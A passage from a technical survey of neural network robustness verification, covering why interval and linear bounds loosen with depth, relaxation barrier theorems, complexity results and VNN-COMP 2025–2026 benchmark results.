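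When the intervals are so wide that nearly every neuron is unstable and most centres are close to zero relative to the interval widths, the average error term rises to r/4. For n = 768, the bounds then widen by a factor of at least 5.5 per layer, which is slower than the factor of 22 for IBP but still exponential. Trained weights are not random, so these figures indicate only the kind of behaviour to expect.

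The share of unstable neurons rises quickly with the size of the input region. If interval centres follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, a radius of 0.1s leaves 8% of neurons unstable, and a radius of s leaves 68%. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) describes the same progression in actual networks. A region containing a single input has no unstable neurons, so linear bounds are exact there. The number of unstable neurons increases as the region grows, and it does so quickly in large networks.

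*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) treats the number of unstable neurons as a good indicator of looseness. In its experiments, the number rose with the size of the perturbation and fell as the margin between classes widened. But changing the number always changes something else about the network, so the paper can't show how much of the looseness unstable neurons cause by themselves.

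Unstable neurons also determine how much computation branch and bound needs to remove looseness. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) identifies the number of neurons a verifier has to split as the main speed bottleneck in exact verification. As *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out, each ReLU neuron that tighter bounds stabilise halves the worst-case number of cases, so stabilising ten reduces it by a factor of 1,024.

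Linear bounds do not widen in proportion to ε, because the strips themselves depend on ε. Zhang and colleagues found no explicit formula for the largest ε that CROWN can certify, so their program searches for it by repeatedly raising or lowering ε and recomputing all the bounds.

### Linear bounds on trained networks

In *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, Szász and Bánhelyi (2024) measured average output widths on six trained networks, using input intervals of width 0.02 and 0.1. The last column shows how many times wider the affine bounds became when the input width increased from 0.02 to 0.1.

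| Network (layers × neurons) | Interval, 0.02 | Interval, 0.1 | Affine, 0.02 | Affine, 0.1 | Affine growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 50 | 4.7 | 24 | 0.89 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 × 100 | 9.6 | 53 | 1.06 | 28 | 27 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 1,089 | 5,385 | 9.35 | 843 | 90 |
| 6 × 500 | 35 | 316 | 0.19 | 132 | about 690 |
| 6 × 500, adversarial training, ε = 0.1 | 96 | 444 | 0.06 | 16 | about 260 |
| 6 × 500, adversarial training, ε = 0.3 | 30 | 171 | 0.05 | 13 | about 270 |

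Interval bounds widened five- to ninefold, roughly as much as the inputs did. Affine bounds widened much more, especially in the deeper networks. On average, they were 108 times narrower than interval bounds for the small regions but only 6 times narrower for the large ones. The feedback between wide intervals and tall strips would produce this pattern, which agrees with the second prediction.

Szász and Bánhelyi also tested a "symbolic" method that encloses each ReLU in the same strip as their affine method, so in exact arithmetic the two should give the same widths. But for the ordinary six-layer network and the larger region, the symbolic method gave a width of 0.41 and the affine method gave 132. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and until someone does, the affine column is weak evidence for any particular rate of growth.

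Krukowski and colleagues compared affine bounds with the outputs at 1,000 random points in each input box, on convolutional networks of several sizes. The widths of the affine bounds stayed fairly close to the sampled widths on a logarithmic scale, even without IBP training. IBP soon gave output intervals of width 1, which are useless because a probability always lies between 0 and 1. Random points rarely reach the extremes of a high-dimensional box, so the true ranges are wider than the sampled ones and the affine bounds are tighter than they appear in the plots. For an equally weighted sum of 784 inputs, for example, 1,000 random points would typically cover only about 7% of the true range.

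Another way to measure looseness is to compare the largest perturbation a method can certify with the smallest one an attack finds that changes the answer. The network's true robustness lies between the two. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Fast-Lin certified 60% of the attack's perturbation size on one toy digit classifier and 44% on another. Solving a linear program for every neuron raised these figures to 87% and 66%. Part of the gap remained even on networks small enough for this method, though some of it may be because the attack missed the smallest perturbation.

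*Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) varied depth more directly, using digit classifiers with 4, 6 and 9 hidden layers of 100 neurons each. It describes the growth of relaxation gaps with depth as a known tendency. Its semidefinite relaxation, which considers pairs of neurons together, came much closer to the attack's result than linear programming did. But it also became loose beyond six hidden layers when it had no bounds on the intermediate neurons.

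Certified perturbation sizes alone can't show how depth affects looseness. On digit classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues certified an average ε of 0.0258 with three layers and 0.0100 with four. Either looser bounds or a less robust network could explain the drop. The measurements on trained networks therefore support the direction of both predictions better than they support any rate of growth. They cover few depths, and the networks also differ in width and training. None of these studies compares linear bounds with the exact range of a network tens of layers deep.

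### Contraction, residual connections and small regions

Layers that shrink their inputs also shrink any error that reaches them. Tang illustrates this with a network whose weights all equal 1/dᵖ, where d is the number of neurons per layer, so each row of weights adds up to d¹⁻ᵖ. The error from the first layer vanishes with depth if p is above 1 and explodes if p is below 1, a change Tang calls a phase transition.

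The vanishing error is of limited use because later layers shrink the signal by the same factor, and with it the margin that the verifier has to prove. Only the first layer of this network can have unstable neurons, since everything after it is non-negative. Random layers have a similar problem. The weights of an orthogonal layer of 768 neurons must be divided by more than 22 before the matrix of their absolute values contracts, and twelve layers scaled this way would shrink the signal by a factor of about 10¹⁶. A network can combine tight bounds with a usable signal only if its weights have a special structure, which training would have to create.

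Residual connections, which most modern deep networks have, limit growth in another way. A residual block adds its input x to the output of a small sub-network g, giving x + g(x). *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which covers convolutional networks, bounds the whole block by linear functions and adds the identity matrix to the sub-network's coefficients. The contributions of x and g(x) can then cancel before the program takes absolute values. IBP has to bound x and g(x) separately and add the radii, but the result is still moderate if g adds only a small change to x.

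Suppose each of twelve blocks computes x + Ux/12, where U is a random orthogonal matrix of width 768. IBP's radii then grow by a factor of 1 + 22/12, or about 2.8, per block. Over all twelve blocks they grow by a factor of about 3 × 10⁵, compared with 10¹⁶ for twelve plain orthogonal layers. The tightest box grows only about 7.5-fold, so IBP is still tens of thousands of times too loose. Using more blocks with proportionally smaller changes makes IBP's bounds wider, just as smaller time steps did for the rotating square, and the total growth approaches e²², or about 4 × 10⁹. Real residual blocks also contain ReLUs and, in transformers, normalisation layers that need their own relaxations.

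Shrinking the input region makes linear bounds exact once every neuron is stable, but IBP stays too wide by about the same factor. Mao and colleagues found a tightness of 0.001 after adversarial training, measured for an infinitely small box, so IBP stays about 1,000 times too wide however small the region is. Rump's tests showed the same difference between plain interval evaluation and the mean value form. But the region may have to be very small. CROWN's average certified ε of 0.00169 on a seven-layer photo classifier is less than half of one brightness level, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 steps.

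## Is there a limit that tighter relaxations cannot pass?

Once a verifier handles linear layers exactly, the remaining looseness in its bounds comes from relaxing the neurons, which a tighter relaxation can reduce. Several theorems limit how much tighter relaxations can achieve, and people often cite them for three different claims: that exact bounds are impossible, that bounds tight enough to prove a property are impossible, and that such bounds exist but take too much computation to find. Only the first claim has a general proof, which covers relaxations used without branch and bound. No theorem shows that the networks people train in practice lack sufficiently tight bounds, or that finding such bounds for them must take too much computation.

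### One neuron at a time

The linear program described earlier relaxes each ReLU to a triangle, which is the tightest convex relaxation if all we know about the neuron is that its input h lies between l and u. (A convex set contains the straight line segment between any two of its points.) *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proved that a large family of methods, including IBP, zonotopes and CROWN, cannot give tighter bounds than this linear program.

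It also includes dual methods. A dual method allows the equations that link the neurons to be violated, but adds a weighted penalty for each violation, and then searches for the weights that give the best guaranteed bound. Applying this to the original network, with exact ReLUs, gives the same bound as applying it to the triangle relaxation. Once every link has a penalty, the problem splits into a separate problem for each neuron, which is to minimise a weighted sum of its input and output over the graph of ReLU. Over a triangle, a weighted sum is smallest at a corner. The corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) all lie on the graph, so the triangle and the exact ReLU have the same minimum.

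The limit applies to α-CROWN as well, as long as a new linear program also bounds each intermediate neuron.

Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years solving such linear programs for digit and photo classifiers, some of them trained for robustness. The linear programs certified perturbations only slightly larger than a fast dual method did, and the smallest perturbations that an attack found were still 1.5 to 5 times larger. The attack may have missed smaller perturbations, but the linear programs also closed little of the gap in cases where exact answers were available.

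### Using all of a neuron's inputs

The triangle relates a neuron's output to a single number, the weighted sum h. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, relate it to every input in that sum. The function

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

shows the difference. If x and y each lie in [0, 1], the triangle gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2. The maximum is then at most (x + y + 1)/2, which can reach 1.5, although the true limit is 1. But x is at most 1, so ReLU(x − y) is also at most 1 − y. Adding y gives exactly 1.

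Tjandraatmadja and colleagues list all the inequalities of this kind for any neuron whose inputs lie in a box, and prove that they give the tightest possible convex relaxation of that neuron. A neuron with 100 inputs can have up to 5 × 10³⁰ of them, but a program never has to include them all. It solves the linear program with a few inequalities, adds the one that the solution violates most, and solves again. Finding the most violated inequality takes time proportional to the number of inputs, and in theory the whole relaxation can be solved in polynomial time.

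The table gives results for two digit classifiers, one with 6 layers of 100 neurons and one with 9 layers of 200. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tried to prove robustness for the first 1,000 test images, leaving out those that the network misclassified. Times are averages per image.

| Method | 6 × 100: proved | Time | 9 × 200: proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 0.7 s | 259 | 5.6 s |
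| DeepPoly with new inequalities | 279 | 8.7 s | 392 | 57 s |
| Linear program, triangles | 201 | 51 s | 307 | 2,825 s |
| Linear program, new inequalities | 429 | 137 s | 528 | 3,451 s |
| Images on which an attack failed | 842 | | 911 | |

On both networks, DeepPoly with the new inequalities verified more images than the triangle linear program and took far less time. The barrier that Salman and colleagues found therefore limits one family of methods, and a modest change is enough to pass it. Even so, among the images on which the attack failed, the best method left about half unverified on the smaller network and 42% on the larger one. The new relaxation still treats each neuron's inputs as independent, which they rarely are after the first layer.

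### Functions that no network makes easy to bound

Rewriting a formula can tighten its interval bounds, as completing the square did for x(1 − x). But *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* shows that some functions have no network for which IBP's bounds are exact, so training cannot always find one. Its example uses three points on a line, with negative labels at −2 and 2 and a positive label at 0. The task is to prove the correct label on every interval of radius less than 1 around each point.

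A network with two hidden neurons has the required property:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|.

The network's output is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside that interval. But on [−r, r], IBP bounds the output by [1 − 2r, 1], so it can prove the positive label only for radii below 0.5.

IBP must fail at some radius below 1 for every network. The output changes sign at −1 and at 1, so by continuity it is zero at both. Suppose the network's last step adds two numbers, which are p and −p at x = −1, and q and −q at x = 1. The midpoint of these two pairs also sums to zero. IBP keeps every pair in the box around them, including the midpoint, whether or not the network can produce it. The midpoint lies strictly inside the box, so the box for an input interval slightly shorter than [−1, 1] still contains it. The full proof extends this argument backward through every kind of layer.

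The theorem does not fix the radius at which IBP fails, and a better network can push it very close to 1. Consider

f(x) = 1 − ReLU((x − 1 + δ)/δ) − ReLU((−x − 1 + δ)/δ).

Both ReLUs stay at zero until |x| exceeds 1 − δ, so IBP proves the positive label for every radius below 1 − δ/2, which is 0.995 when δ = 0.01. The network still has only two hidden neurons, but its weights are now 100 times larger and its output changes steeply near the boundary.

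The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. If such a network's outputs alternate between exactly +1 and −1 at points spaced 2 apart on a line, IBP cannot prove all the points robust at radius α when there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of them. That is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1. Along the line, neurons that have switched on stay on, so later neurons must cancel their slopes each time the function turns. IBP adds the absolute values of these slopes, so they do not cancel in its bounds. A deeper network can use later ReLUs to cut off the excess, and the stricter limit does not apply to it.

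In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked the same question about tighter relaxations. They call a relaxation precise for a network if it gives the exact output range on every input box. The table shows whether every function of a given kind can be represented by a network for which the relaxation is precise. The first three columns of answers concern piecewise linear functions of one input.

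| Relaxation | Monotone | Convex | Any | max(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly, fixed lower slope | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Whole layer jointly | yes | yes | yes | yes |

No finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y), however large, has precise triangle bounds. This is surprising because the function's exact range is easy to find. Its largest value on a box is the larger of the two upper limits. To prove the result, Baader and colleagues look at the network in a tiny neighbourhood of a point where x = y. A finite network has only finitely many linear pieces, so they can choose a neighbourhood in which every neuron either keeps its state or switches exactly on the line x = y. Within it, they can collapse all the layers into y + ReLU(x − y), the formula with an upper limit of 1.5 instead of 1, without loosening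 the triangle bounds.

On a square with sides of length s, the excess is s/2. A complicated network could make the squares where this excess occurs very small, and the excess may then be too small to matter. The theorem also covers only relaxations based on the weighted sum h. The inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also relax one neuron at a time, but they give the exact answer for the same formula.

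### Relaxing whole layers together

A joint relaxation of several neurons can be tighter than separate triangles. In the earlier two-neuron example, separate triangles give an upper limit of 3, while a joint relaxation gives the exact limit of 2. The strongest joint relaxation takes the smallest convex set around all the inputs and outputs of a layer. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even this relaxation can have arbitrarily large error.

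Their proof uses an input x in [−1, 1] and a first layer that computes

u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x).

As x increases, the point (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns towards (2, 1). Any convex set that contains both ends of this bent path also contains the straight line between them, and therefore the point (1, 0.5), which the network never produces. The later layers compute

2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − 0.5|.

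This has a true minimum of T on the path but is zero at (1, 0.5), so the relaxation cannot give a lower bound above zero. T can be any positive number, and for other networks the ratio of the computed width to the true width is also unbounded.

Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not remove the problem, even if they make up 99% of the network's layers. One can add enough layers between the bend and the final computation, each copying its input unchanged, that no group of jointly relaxed layers spans both. Only a relaxation of the whole network at once is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues extend the result to the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh, and have checked their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

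For the network with the bent path, the relaxation's bounds are too loose to prove even that the output is positive. Splitting the range of x once, at 0, fixes this, because the path is straight on both [−1, 0] and [0, 1], and the bounds on each half are exact. The harder cases depend on adding layers that do nothing, which nobody would put into a real network. The theorem shows that every such relaxation fails on some network, but not how often this happens or how large the error is on a trained one.

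### Tight enough bounds

Mao and colleagues also show that their strongest single-layer relaxation becomes exact if one may rewrite the network. Their abstract speaks of polynomially many extra neurons, and the proof needs only two for each output. If the output y has true minimum m and true maximum n on the input region, the rewritten network ends with

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This leaves values between m and n unchanged, raises lower values to m, and reduces higher values to n. A joint relaxation can use the fact that the difference between the two ReLUs always lies between 0 and n − m, so its bounds are exactly [m, n]. However, building this network requires already knowing m and n, which the verifier was supposed to find. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is not practical.

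They present this rewriting as something that single-neuron relaxations cannot do, but on one fixed region even plain IBP can do it. The formula

n − ReLU(n − m − ReLU(y − m))

cuts off the same values, and IBP bounds it by exactly [m, n], however loose its bounds on y are. Baader and colleagues use the same nested form to build functions that IBP can bound exactly. Their impossibility result for max(x, y) requires one network to work on every box, whereas the rewriting of Mao and colleagues has to work on only one. The two results therefore do not separate the relaxations in the way the paper suggests. The function max(x, y) itself does, because a joint relaxation bounds it exactly on every box.

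Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved a stronger positive result in 2020. For any continuous function on a bounded region, and any error ε above zero, some finite ReLU network has IBP bounds within ε of the function's true range on every box in the region. This is consistent with the three-point theorem, which rules out an error of exactly zero. So even IBP, the loosest of the standard methods, can give bounds tight enough to prove a property, provided that the property holds with some margin and one is free to choose the network.

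For networks computed in floating-point arithmetic, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that for any function, rounded to floating-point numbers, there is a network whose interval bounds are exact on every box of inputs between −1 and 1. The three-point argument fails here because it relies on continuity, and the output can jump from negative to positive between one floating-point input and the next without ever being zero.

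These networks can be enormous. For each level set (the inputs where the function is at least a certain value), the construction of Hwang and colleagues uses a separate component for every box that fits inside the set. With only 16 possible values per input, there are 136 intervals for one input and about 2 × 10²¹ boxes for ten inputs. A single input in ordinary 32-bit precision has about 2 × 10¹⁸ intervals between −1 and 1. These numbers describe one construction and are not lower limits, so much smaller networks may exist for useful functions. But the theorem gives no method for finding them, and *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* cites a proof that translating an arbitrary network into a form that interval analysis can handle is NP-hard.

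### The computation required

For an existing ReLU network, branch and bound can reach any required precision if it can work through enough cases. Mao and colleagues show that a joint relaxation can need far fewer cases, because it is exact whenever the set of possible values stays convex after every layer, even if some neurons are unstable. Their example finds the largest of d numbers by comparing them one after another. For exact bounds, branch and bound with DeepPoly needs 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases, or 524,288 for 20 numbers, while the joint relaxation needs one. In general, though, computing the joint relaxation of a wide layer can take a great deal of computation, and Mao and colleagues leave practical algorithms to future research. A verifier that only has to prove a property can stop long before its bounds are exact.

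The strongest evidence that some cases must take a long time is a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and co-authors that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input in a region violates a given property. A violating input is easy to check once found, so the problem is in the class NP. One can show that it is as hard as any problem in NP by building a network that encodes a logical formula.

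The formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause is a classic NP-complete problem. A simple encoding gives the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and adds up two kinds of terms:

- For the clause above, ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
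- For each variable, a − ReLU(2a − 1). This equals the smaller of a and 1 − a, so it is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1.

No term is ever negative, so the output reaches zero exactly when the formula has a solution. One hidden layer is enough.

Even approximating the minimum to within 0.4 is NP-hard in this example, because the minimum is 0 if the formula has a solution and at least 1 if it doesn't. Suppose it has no solution. Then rounding every input to 0 or 1 leaves at least one clause false. If the rounding moved that clause's three inputs by a total of s, then before rounding the clause's own term was at least 1 − s and the variable terms added up to at least s, so the output was at least 1.

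Proving robustness means showing that no violating input exists, so Mao and colleagues describe it as coNP-hard. If NP and coNP differ, as most computer scientists expect, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness in any proof system. A better relaxation could not avoid this limit, and neither could a method that only checks a proof supplied to it.

Like the classical hardness results, all of this concerns the worst case, and there is no reason to expect a network trained to recognise digits to contain a hard logical formula. Practical evidence from the years around the proof is mixed. Salman and colleagues report that Reluplex, Katz and co-authors' solver, could take several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation for a network with five inputs and 300 neurons. They also cite a later exact solver that could handle medium-sized networks. It was fast on networks trained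 with a convex relaxation but much slower on others.

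## How large are the networks that have actually been verified?

The largest network in the field's yearly competition has 138 million parameters, and in 2026 the winning program settled all 18 problems about it. Parameter count is still a poor guide to what a verifier can handle, since the same program left 77 of 200 problems open on two networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

### The competition

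The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020. Universities and companies propose benchmarks, which are sets of related problems that each combine a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen programs on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems in total. The organisers run every program on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and ten of the thirteen teams chose a machine with one graphics card and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. The rules allow about six hours per benchmark, so a benchmark with 200 problems has time limits of around 100 seconds per problem.

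A program earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the scores so that every benchmark counts equally.

"Solved" can therefore mean two things. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, but 1,182 of these solutions were counterexamples, which a program can find by searching, without any tight bound. (α,β-CROWN combines the two methods it is named after with branch and bound.)

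### Large networks and hard networks

The table shows how many problems α,β-CROWN solved in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved 2025 | Solved 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photo classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
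| TinyImageNet, photo classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, photo classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| cGAN, image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| NN4Sys, database and video systems | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 of 194 | 194 of 194 |
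| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| SAT ReLU, logical formulas | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The verification problems for VGG16, a standard image classifier, range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN solved fifteen of them in under 27 seconds each and the other three in about 1,100 seconds each, close to the average limit of 1,200 seconds. Only one other program solved any of those three.

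When only a few pixels can change, the verification problem is much smaller than the network. Changing one pixel varies at most three inputs, one for each colour. It can affect only 576 of the 3.2 million neurons in VGG16's first layer, because each of them takes input from a window of 3 by 3 pixels. The other neurons in that layer have fixed inputs, so they are stable. Ladner and colleagues give the number of changed pixels but not how far each may change, so their result can't be compared directly with those for other image networks.

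Vision transformers apply the architecture of language models to images. In this benchmark, each pixel value may change by up to 1/255, or one brightness level. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, kept the networks narrow, with only two or three layers, and replaced a normalisation step that is hard to bound. The team also removed images on which an attack succeeded and images that a method like plain CROWN could easily verify. The 62% success rate in 2026 therefore applies to problems of intermediate difficulty, and the rate on a random sample of images would probably be higher.

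Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, and those with published timings took about a second each. If the proofs are correct, this is a major advance, but there are reasons for caution. ACT proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues also warn that the transformer benchmark may not expose an unsound verifier, because it contains hardly any properties with known counterexamples. In 2025, a program called NNV took first place on the CIFAR-100 benchmark with 190 reported proofs on 200 problems, but α,β-CROWN had counterexamples to 29 of the same problems, so at least 19 of the proofs had to be wrong. A second scoring, which allowed for small rounding differences, marked exactly 19 as incorrect.

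The networks have not grown recently. The published lists of sizes for 2025 and 2026 are identical, and VGG16, added in 2022, is still the largest network on them. (The 2026 list omits five new benchmarks, two of which reuse the small ACAS Xu networks.) The organisers seem to draw new CIFAR-100 images each year, so the rise on that benchmark from 129 to 160 may not all reflect better verification. Both reports list the same version of another verifier, NeuralSAT, whose count also rose, from 112 to 137. If that listing is right, much of the increase came from easier images.

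Progress since 2017 is clearer on ACAS Xu, a set of networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

### Does splitting work only in few dimensions?

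The fourth prediction was that splitting a problem into cases would make verification succeed only for networks with few effective dimensions. Results on the low-dimensional benchmarks fit this prediction well. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved every problem, although the input region is a square with sides of 4 and the largest network has 67 million parameters. In the cGAN benchmark, one network generates a picture of a road with a vehicle at a given distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. Thousands of pixel values pass from the first network to the second, but they all depend on five inputs, whose ranges a program can split.

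SAT ReLU is a harder test for the prediction. It encodes random logical formulas as networks, much like the construction in the previous section. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, or about 10³⁰, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 100 problems within about 100 seconds each. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but it doesn't have to, because a good bound can rule out most combinations at once. Random formulas of this size are also often easy for ordinary logic solvers.

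SuperSimple, a deliberately basic 2026 entry, gives a rough measure of how much splitting helps because it never splits. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if neither proves the property. The table counts only proofs.

| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN, aircraft taxiing | 4 | 14 | 59 |
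| ACAS Xu | 5 | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 30 | 161 | 418 |
| NN4Sys | 1–308 | 26 | 194 |
| CORA, image classifiers | 784 or 3,072 | 21 | 25 |
| Malware classifiers | about 4,000 | 120 | 121 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 0 | 139 |

On the first four benchmarks, α,β-CROWN proved between 2.6 and 7.5 times as many properties as SuperSimple. On the malware classifiers it added almost nothing, because α-CROWN's bounds alone were nearly always tight enough. The last two rows contradict a simple version of the prediction, in which only the number of inputs matters. The comparison exaggerates the effect in those rows, since both benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could verify, and SuperSimple ran without a graphics card. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved far more properties than plain linear bounds did on networks with thousands of inputs.

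It did so by splitting neurons instead of inputs. That result is consistent with the prediction if only a few unstable neurons mattered to each property, but the competition doesn't publish how many neurons a program had to split. The results so far support the prediction for inputs, but it hasn't been tested for neurons.

The best evidence on size comes from a 2026 benchmark that compares networks of different widths trained with the same method. The benchmark tested α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. For perturbations of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 658 properties timed out on the ordinary network and 1,433 on a wider version. On TinyImageNet, timeouts rose from 236 to 401, but for perturbations of 8/255 they hardly changed, from 134 to 132. Extra width can therefore make verification much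 harder, but the effect depends on the network that training produces.

### Cutting planes and clipping

Tighter bounds reduce the number of cases because a program can settle each case sooner. α,β-CROWN tightens its bounds with cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that the real network always satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. One kind, from Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, relates a neuron to all its inputs.

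A program can also derive cutting planes from cases it has finished. Suppose it has proved the property whenever neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. Any counterexample must differ from this pattern in at least one place. If sᵢ is 1 when neuron i is on and 0 when it is off, then

s₁ + s₂ + (1 − s₃) ≤ 2,

and the program can use this inequality in every remaining case.

Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, shrinks the region itself. The earlier example network z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1], shows how. Suppose we want to prove that z never exceeds 2.5. CROWN's upper bound is x₁ + 2, which reaches 3, so the proof fails. But the same bound shows that z can exceed 2.5 only if x₁ is above 0.5. The program can therefore discard the rest of the box and keep x₁ in [0.5, 1]. Both neurons' inputs now lie in [−0.5, 2], which gives tighter chords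 and a new bound of

z ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves the property without any splitting. Splitting the original box at x₁ = 0 would have left an upper limit of 2.67 in one half.

Kaulen and colleagues report that Clip-and-Verify reduced both problem size and total running time by more than 50% on stability problems for neural network controllers. This is useful, but if the number of cases doubles with each unstable neuron, halving the work lets the verifier handle only one more unstable neuron in the same time.

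### Balls instead of boxes

Some robustness questions concern an ℓ₂ ball, the set of inputs within a given straight-line distance of the original input. Enclosing this ball in a box is wasteful when the number of dimensions n is large, because the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

Suppose a layer has n neurons whose inputs z₁, …, zₙ can be any point in a ball of radius 1 around zero, and we want an upper limit for the sum of their ReLUs. The true maximum is √n, which occurs when every input equals 1/√n. Each input on its own ranges from −1 to 1, so CROWN uses the chord (zᵢ + 1)/2 for every neuron and gets

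Σ ReLU(zᵢ) ≤ ½Σzᵢ + n/2.

The constant n/2 allows for every chord being at its loosest at once. But ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, and the coordinates of a point in the ball have absolute values that add up to at most √n, so the constant can be reduced to √n/2. With 784 neurons, this lowers the upper bound on the sum of the ReLU outputs from 406 to 28, which is the exact maximum.

The 2025 method SDP-CROWN obtains such constants from semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that can account for how several neurons vary together. Solving full semidefinite relaxations takes too much computation beyond about ten thousand neurons, but SDP-CROWN computes the resulting linear bounds from a formula and passes them back through the layers as CROWN does.

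SDP-CROWN works well on networks trained to limit how much each layer can amplify its input. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is much weaker on others. A rotated ball is still a ball, so the rotations that make IBP's bounds so loose don't loosen SDP-CROWN's. But a weight matrix that stretches some directions more than others turns the ball into a tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN has to enclose this in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes, which causes the same wrapping effect that occurs with boxes. In suitably scaled coordinates, the enclosure widens the set in its narrowest direction by the ratio of the matrix's largest stretch to its smallest.

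Chiu and colleagues call this geometric loss, because the program works with a larger set than the true one. They distinguish it from functional loss, which occurs when the program doesn't find the best linear bound for the set it has. α-CROWN has no functional loss on a box, so its looseness at each layer comes from using the box. SDP-CROWN works with a smaller set but keeps α-CROWN's slopes, which may not be the best for that set.

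Their new method, published in November 2026, reduces both losses. It describes each layer's inputs as Wx + b, where x lies in the set computed for the previous layer, so the set can tilt and stretch with the weights. Lohner's moving frame uses a similar idea. For a ball of inputs, the description is exact at the first layer, and the only error at later layers comes from earlier ones. The method also optimises the slopes and constants of its linear bounds together. Proving these bounds valid would require checking a large semidefinite condition, so the method uses a stricter condition based on diagonal dominance, which is faster to check and still guarantees that the bounds are correct.

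On five classifiers of digits and small photographs that had not received the special training, the share of images verified was 17% to 57.5% higher than with the best earlier methods. With branch and bound, the improvement was 27% to 63.5%. These are large gains in tightness on small networks. The √n advantage also depends on the region being a ball, whereas the image benchmarks in VNN-COMP mostly use boxes. Chiu and colleagues describe extensions to other shapes, but the gains reported here are for balls.

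### Memory

Larger networks also need more memory, and using more graphics cards only partly solves this. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the slopes α-CROWN optimises become the bottleneck once branch and bound is added.

A fully connected network with n layers of N neurons has about nN² weights. If every neuron is unstable and each backward pass has its own slopes, a neuron in layer k needs a slope for each of the (k − 1)N neurons before it. The whole network therefore needs N²n(n − 1)/2 slopes, or (n − 1)/2 times the number of weights.

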